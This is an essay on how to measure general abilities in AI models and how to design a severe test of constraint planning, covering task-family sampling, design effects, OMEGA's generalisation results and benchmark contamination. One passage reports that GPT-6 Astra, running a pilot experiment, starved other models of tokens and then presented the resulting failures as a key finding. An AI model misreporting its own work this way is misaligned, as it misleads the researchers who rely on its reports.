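A general factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that any one model has a general ability. For example, a company could build three models, each containing separate programs for spelling, chess and translation that share nothing. If it spent more on each new model, the scores in all three subjects might rise from 20% to 50% to 80%. The scores would then correlate perfectly across subjects, and one factor, the company's budget, would explain all the variation. But no model would have an ability that it uses in more than one subject.

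Real tables mix small models with large ones and old models with new ones, so some of the correlation must arise this way. In the study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Comparing models of similar size and date would remove much of this effect but would leave fewer models to compare.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If every model in the table could reason equally well and they differed only in what they knew, factor analysis would show a knowledge factor and no sign of reasoning. In studies of models or people, an ability that all the subjects share to the same degree produces no variation to analyse.

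The choice of tests also affects the answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its strong factor partly to a weakness in current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains of creativity. The figure was still 76.8% after the researchers removed the variance explained by fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They conclude that creativity isn't just fluid reasoning. That seems right, but the models' size and training could still be raising all the creativity scores together.

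*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a "bifactor" model that separates the general part of a score from the rest. In this model, every answer depends on a general factor and on a second factor that affects only one benchmark. A large second factor would mean that the benchmark measured something the others didn't, which might be a distinct skill or the effect of practice for that test. The model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which the paper describes as unlikely for human abilities.

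A single scale can help compare models, but a high rank on it doesn't guarantee good work on a particular job. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one index at the research group Epoch AI, so that they can compare models too far apart for any one test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

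To learn whether one model has a general ability, researchers have to experiment on that model, because a table of scores can't show whether its skills share any machinery, however many models the table includes. They could train the model further on planning problems alone and see whether it also gets better at legal reasoning, compared with a copy that had the same amount of training on something else. They could also switch off the neurons that matter for planning and see which other skills get worse. If legal reasoning improved in the first experiment and got worse in the second, while simple recall of facts stayed the same in both, planning and legal reasoning would probably share some machinery.

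## Designing a test that varies task families and difficulty

All testers can choose the problems they set, though few can retrain a leading model or switch off its neurons. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a system "can plan under constraints", meaning that it can arrange people, times and resources to meet every stated requirement. Testers have to make most of the decisions that affect the answer before they see any scores.

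### Say what would count against the claim

The claim that a system "can plan under constraints" is too vague for any result to refute. A testable version is that the system finds a valid plan for at least 80% of problems that most people can solve within half an hour, in kinds of planning it has had no chance to practise. The system may use notes but may not run code. If it falls clearly short of 80% in several kinds of planning, the claim is false.

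Banning code is a choice about what to test. A system that can run code might hand the whole problem to a standard scheduling program, and the test would then measure whether the system can translate requirements into a formal language. That skill is useful and may be all an employer cares about, but a claim about it is separate and needs its own test.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues report a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Many of the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure loosely, or in a way other researchers would dispute, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The reviewers also criticised benchmarks that reuse existing questions because they are convenient. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how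 the model handles awkward numbers.

### List the families, then draw from the list

Testers can list the population of task families before choosing any, so that they don't just use whatever is at hand. For planning, they could ask hospital managers, dispatchers, cooks and event organisers what they have to arrange. The list might include nurse rotas, delivery rounds, exam timetables and a dinner cooked in one oven. Testers should merge families that need the same skill, or the list will look more varied than it is. The comparison of program lengths that ARC Prize used to weed out similar games would help identify these families.

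Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows that existing benchmarks are far from a sample of this kind. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, started from a government list of 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs. The 29 benchmarks in its index cover 924 of those tasks, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. A model could do well on every benchmark in the index and still be untested on most kinds of work.

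Some testers deliberately leave out parts of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. They omit government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking where expensive models will be worth their price, but the results support claims only about the chosen fields.

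Suppose the planning list has 65 families. The testers pick five at random for developing prompts and software, then draw 20 of the remaining 60 for the test.

If a system fails a share p of the task families in a large pool, the chance that it passes all n randomly drawn families is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A system that passes all 10 families drawn might still fail up to 26% of the pool. Passing all 20 lowers the bound to 14%, and lowering it to 5% requires passing all 59.

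If the list has only 60 families, testing 20 of them gives a somewhat tighter bound. If the system would fail on seven of the 60, a random draw of 20 would miss all seven 4.8% of the time. So if the system passes all 20, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on no more than six of the 60. This bound doesn't cover kinds of planning that aren't on the list.

### A thousand problems can be worth 93

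Fifty problems from each of the 20 families make a test of 1,000, which sounds like a lot of evidence. But problems from one family tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with a within-family correlation, which is 0 if knowing one result in a family is no help in predicting another and 1 if all the results in a family are the same. They then calculate a *design effect*, the factor by which the correlation shrinks the sample:

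design effect = 1 + (problems per family − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 problems provide about as much information about the system's average score as 93 independent ones. For a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. A tester who treated all 1,000 problems as independent would wrongly calculate it as 2.5 points.

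Writing more problems for the same families hardly helps. With 20 families and a correlation of 0.2 between results within a family, even an unlimited number of problems would be worth only 100 independent ones. Spreading 1,000 problems over 100 families would make them worth about 357. The obstacle is that someone has to write and check a generator for each family.

### Harder problems with answers of the same length

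A generator, a program that produces new problems, needs a difficulty setting. A setting that mainly makes the answer longer causes problems, as the Tower of Hanoi showed.

In an exam-timetable family, the system might have to place 12 exams in four time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are about 16.8 million ways to place them. Valid timetables become rarer as the generator adds pairs of exams that share a student, but the answer is always 12 lines long.

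Adding clashes doesn't always make a timetabling problem harder, because enough of them can force nearly every placement. The testers should therefore grade each problem by how much searching a conventional program has to do, then check the grades against how long people take. The times people take also put different task families on a common scale, which the claim's half-hour limit requires.

The program should confirm that each problem has a solution, except for a share made impossible on purpose, such as fitting five exams that all clash with one another into four slots. These problems should be impossible for several different reasons, or a system could pass by learning to look for a single pattern.

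Each task family gets 50 problems at the difficulty named in the claim and a few at easier and harder levels. The extra levels show where the success rate starts to fall, as the time-horizon curves did for software tasks.

### OMEGA's three ways of changing a problem

Problems can also differ from familiar ones in kind. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark built around three such differences. It has 40 problem generators in six areas, including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator has its own measure of complexity, such as grid size or the number of corners of a polygon.

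The team tested four leading models of early 2025 on 100 problems at each level. Accuracy started near the maximum and fell to nearly zero as complexity rose. These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The design has held up better. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems at a time so that they could control what it had practised. They then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in a known way. The average gains in the table's first row come from Dziri (2025), a summary for the Allen Institute for AI.

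| Change between training and test | Example | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems of one kind | From rectangles in an octagon to rectangles in a 12-sided figure | Up 38 points on familiar problems and 19 on harder ones |
| Two skills combined | From common factors of integers and roots of polynomials to common factors of polynomials | Large gains on most single skills, little or none on combinations |
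| A new approach | From counting words case by case to counting all and subtracting | Often still 0% |

In the last example, the solver has to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Going through the cases takes longer as n grows. A much quicker method is to start with the 3^n words that unlimited copies would allow and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, since only those use too many copies. This gives 3^n − 3.

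The averages hide large differences between task families. On logic-grid puzzles, where the model had started at about 30%, training added 61 points on familiar levels and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, it added 31 points on familiar levels but only 8 on harder ones. On finding the greatest common factor of two integers, the model scored 3% at level 5 both before and after training on levels 1 to 4.

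Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens familiar methods but does little to help a model combine them or find new ones. Their evidence about combining methods is weaker than it looks. If a model succeeds at each of two skills 70% of the time, it should solve about 49% of problems that need both, even if combining them adds no difficulty. Even after training, the model in their study solved only 22% of pattern-matching problems, so it could hardly have done better on problems that needed pattern matching and another skill.

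The combined problems may also require skills beyond the two being combined. In OMEGA's example, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4. The answer is x^2 + 1, which has no real roots, but the matching training example only involves finding real roots. A solver that applied what it had practised would find no real root in common and might wrongly answer 1.

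Some of the complexity settings have the same fault as the Tower of Hanoi, in that raising them mostly makes the problem longer. One standard procedure finds the rank of a matrix, and a bigger matrix mostly requires more of the same arithmetic. When DeepSeek-R1 got these problems wrong, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% at level 1 to below 40% at level 7, and the share spent on guesses rose. The calculations it did make became more accurate, so its failures on large matrices seem to come partly from doing too little of the calculation.

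Training can hide an ability. On matrix-rank problems that called for a new approach, a model scored 70% before training and 30 points lower after training on standard matrix-rank problems. Testing only the trained model would therefore have underestimated the original.

The planning test can use all three changes. The generators can already make the timetabling problems harder. To combine skills, the testers can ask for both an exam timetable and a rota for the staff who supervise the exams, where each limits the other. They can then compare the score on the combined task with the product of the scores on the two separate parts. To require a new approach, they can hide five mutually clashing exams in a large problem with fewer than five time slots. A solver that tries one placement after another may search for a very long time, but one that finds these five exams can prove in one line that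 no timetable exists.

### Families the developers haven't seen

The 20 test families and their generators should stay secret until the test is over. If only the individual problems are secret, a developer can produce any number of similar ones. The 40 families that were not drawn should stay secret for longer, because the testers will need them for the next generation of models.

Scores from Mercor show how much this may matter. The company tested models on a public set of tasks from 44 occupations and on its own extension of that set.

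| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 came last of these five on the public tasks and first on the extension. If the new tasks were only harder, every score would fall, but a change of leader would be a little surprising. Practice on the public tasks would explain both the lower scores and the new leader, but so would a different mix of work or stricter marking. Mercor also has a commercial interest in new benchmarks.

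Human win rates can help separate a game's difficulty from a model's familiarity with it. Epoch AI's researchers tested models on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which is almost ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel, which models know less about. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The higher win rate doesn't prove that Astra played without relying on what it had read about the original, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are 3.4 times as high in the sequel, while Astra's are 2.6 times as high. This is consistent with Astra benefiting somewhat from knowing the older game and playing well without that knowledge. The comparison is rough, because expert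 players have also had far longer to learn the original.

### Conditions, cues and human testers

Before the test, the testers fix the background conditions and an elicitation budget. They might give each system the same spending limit per problem and 40 hours of staff time to improve its prompts and harness, using only the five development families. After that, nobody changes anything. Fine-tuning on the development families needs its own limit because of what training did to the small model in OMEGA.

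A limit set too low can make a model look less capable than it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run on other models. Astra allowed the models so few tokens that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human testers have made the same mistake. Counting the runs that hit a limit and reporting them separately would catch it.

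It also helps to change one condition at a time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% when the index came out to 15.8% for Fable 5. But the newer models also had stronger software around them. The increase is real for a customer who gets both the model and the software, but we can't tell from the two figures alone how much of it came from the model.

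The test also needs controls for cues, as in Pfungst's work with Clever Hans. If the generator builds each timetable from a hidden solution, it may list the exams in the order of their slots, and a system could succeed by copying that order. Shuffling the list removes the cue without changing the problem. The testers should also run a simple program that puts each exam in the first free slot. If this program solves most of the problems in a family, the family doesn't require much planning.

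The system tries each problem three times. The first try counts towards the claim, and the other two show whether the system fails the same problems each time. Pass^k summarises this consistency. Repeats don't make up for having few task families, because they add no new kinds of problem.

People should get the same instructions, worked examples, feedback and time limits as the systems, with pen and paper in place of the systems' notes. They should also try the harder levels and the changed versions, and the results should include those who gave up. If most people fail a task family that is supposed to take half an hour, it is mislabelled, regardless of the systems' scores.

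### The rule for passing, and Mayo's severe tests

The testers now need a pass mark for each family, such as 40 of its 50 problems. A system with a steady 90% success rate would miss this mark in a given family about 1% of the time, but over 20 families it would have about a 17% chance of missing it at least once. With only 20 problems per family and a pass mark of 16, that chance would be 59%. Extra problems in each family may add little information about other families, but they make a good system less likely to fail by bad luck.

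The rule can also allow one miss, in which case the 90% system would pass the whole test more than 98% of the time. The conclusion would be weaker, because a system that fails one of the 20 families might fail up to 11 of the 60 on the list instead of six. A system with a true success rate of 70% would reach the mark in about 8% of families, but it would have practically no chance of reaching it in 19.

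The testers write all this down before the first run, including which faults would justify excluding a task family. Otherwise they could too easily find a fault in whichever family gave an unwelcome result.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that a result that agrees with a claim is good evidence for it only if the test was *severe*, meaning that the result would very probably have been different if the claim were false. If a teacher sets only questions the class has rehearsed, pupils will get high marks whether or not they understand the subject, so the marks are no evidence that they do.

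Suppose the system passes all 20 families. If it would fail seven or more of the 60, this result had at most a 4.8% chance of happening, so the claim that it would fail no more than six has passed a severe test. The claim that the system can plan in unfamiliar situations has passed a severe test only if the families were secret. If the developers had practised all 60, a system with a stored method for each would have passed just as easily.

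If the system fails 15 families and someone concludes that it can't plan under constraints, Mayo's standard applies to that claim too. The test was severe only if a system that could plan would very probably have passed. Testers can support this by showing that the system solved the easiest problems in the same format and rarely ran out of tokens, and that people passed under the same conditions. The low ARC-AGI-3 scores in the spring did not come from a severe test of the claim that language models can't learn new games, because the harness discarded the models' reasoning, which would have held back a capable model too.

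A test's severity depends on which alternative explanations the testers thought of. A test that would catch memorised answers can still miss a cue that nobody suspected, as the commission that watched Hans in 1904 did.

### Does the score predict anything outside the test?

Even a well-built test may not predict how well a system does the work people want from it, so testers should compare test results with performance on that work. Epoch AI did this with its own work in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to its staff.

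The November round is a reason not to rely on benchmarks alone, because none of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its benchmark index.

An index also averages over differences in what models are good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but trailed Fable 164 to 167 on software engineering.

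A small set of real tasks gives only a rough comparison of models. The October round had 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 9 points, so even a 15-point lead could be luck. The ranking also depends on the kind of work tested. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the benchmark by Kan and colleagues but was weak at software engineering, so a software company might still prefer another model. An employer should rely on the set of tasks most similar to the job.

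Epoch's average also doesn't measure the share of its work that AI can do. Hong and colleagues point out that work that meets 65% of the standards still goes back for revision. However, they also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for measuring progress, but it always makes AI look further from doing the job than it is.

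### What each pattern of results supports

The table applies to the planning test described above. Each claim is limited to the stated difficulty and conditions.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High average on families chosen for convenience | The system does well on these families |
| High average, but several of the 20 families near zero | It can do the families it passed, and probably has similar gaps among the untested ones |
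| Passes all 20 families, which its developers could have practised | It can handle at least 54 of the 60 listed families, perhaps by methods learned for each |
| Passes all 20 families, which were secret | It can handle at least 54 of the 60, and can probably reason about unfamiliar planning problems |
| Passes 19 of 20 secret families | The same, but for at least 49 of the 60 |
| Passes until the testers remove a cue | It can use the cue, with no evidence that it can plan |
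| Gets worse as answers get longer, but not as problems need more search | It can find plans but can't carry out long ones reliably |
| Gets worse as problems need more search, with answers of equal length | It can plan up to the level where its success falls |
| Does well on two skills, but far below their product on the combination | It has both skills and has trouble with these combined problems |
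| Solves most problems in some tries, few in every try | It has the ability but is unreliable |
| Fails most families, and so do people | None about the system, until the testers check the problems |
| Fails most families, though people pass and it solves easy problems in the same format | It can't do this kind of planning under these conditions |
| Refuses or doesn't attempt most problems | No attempts observed |
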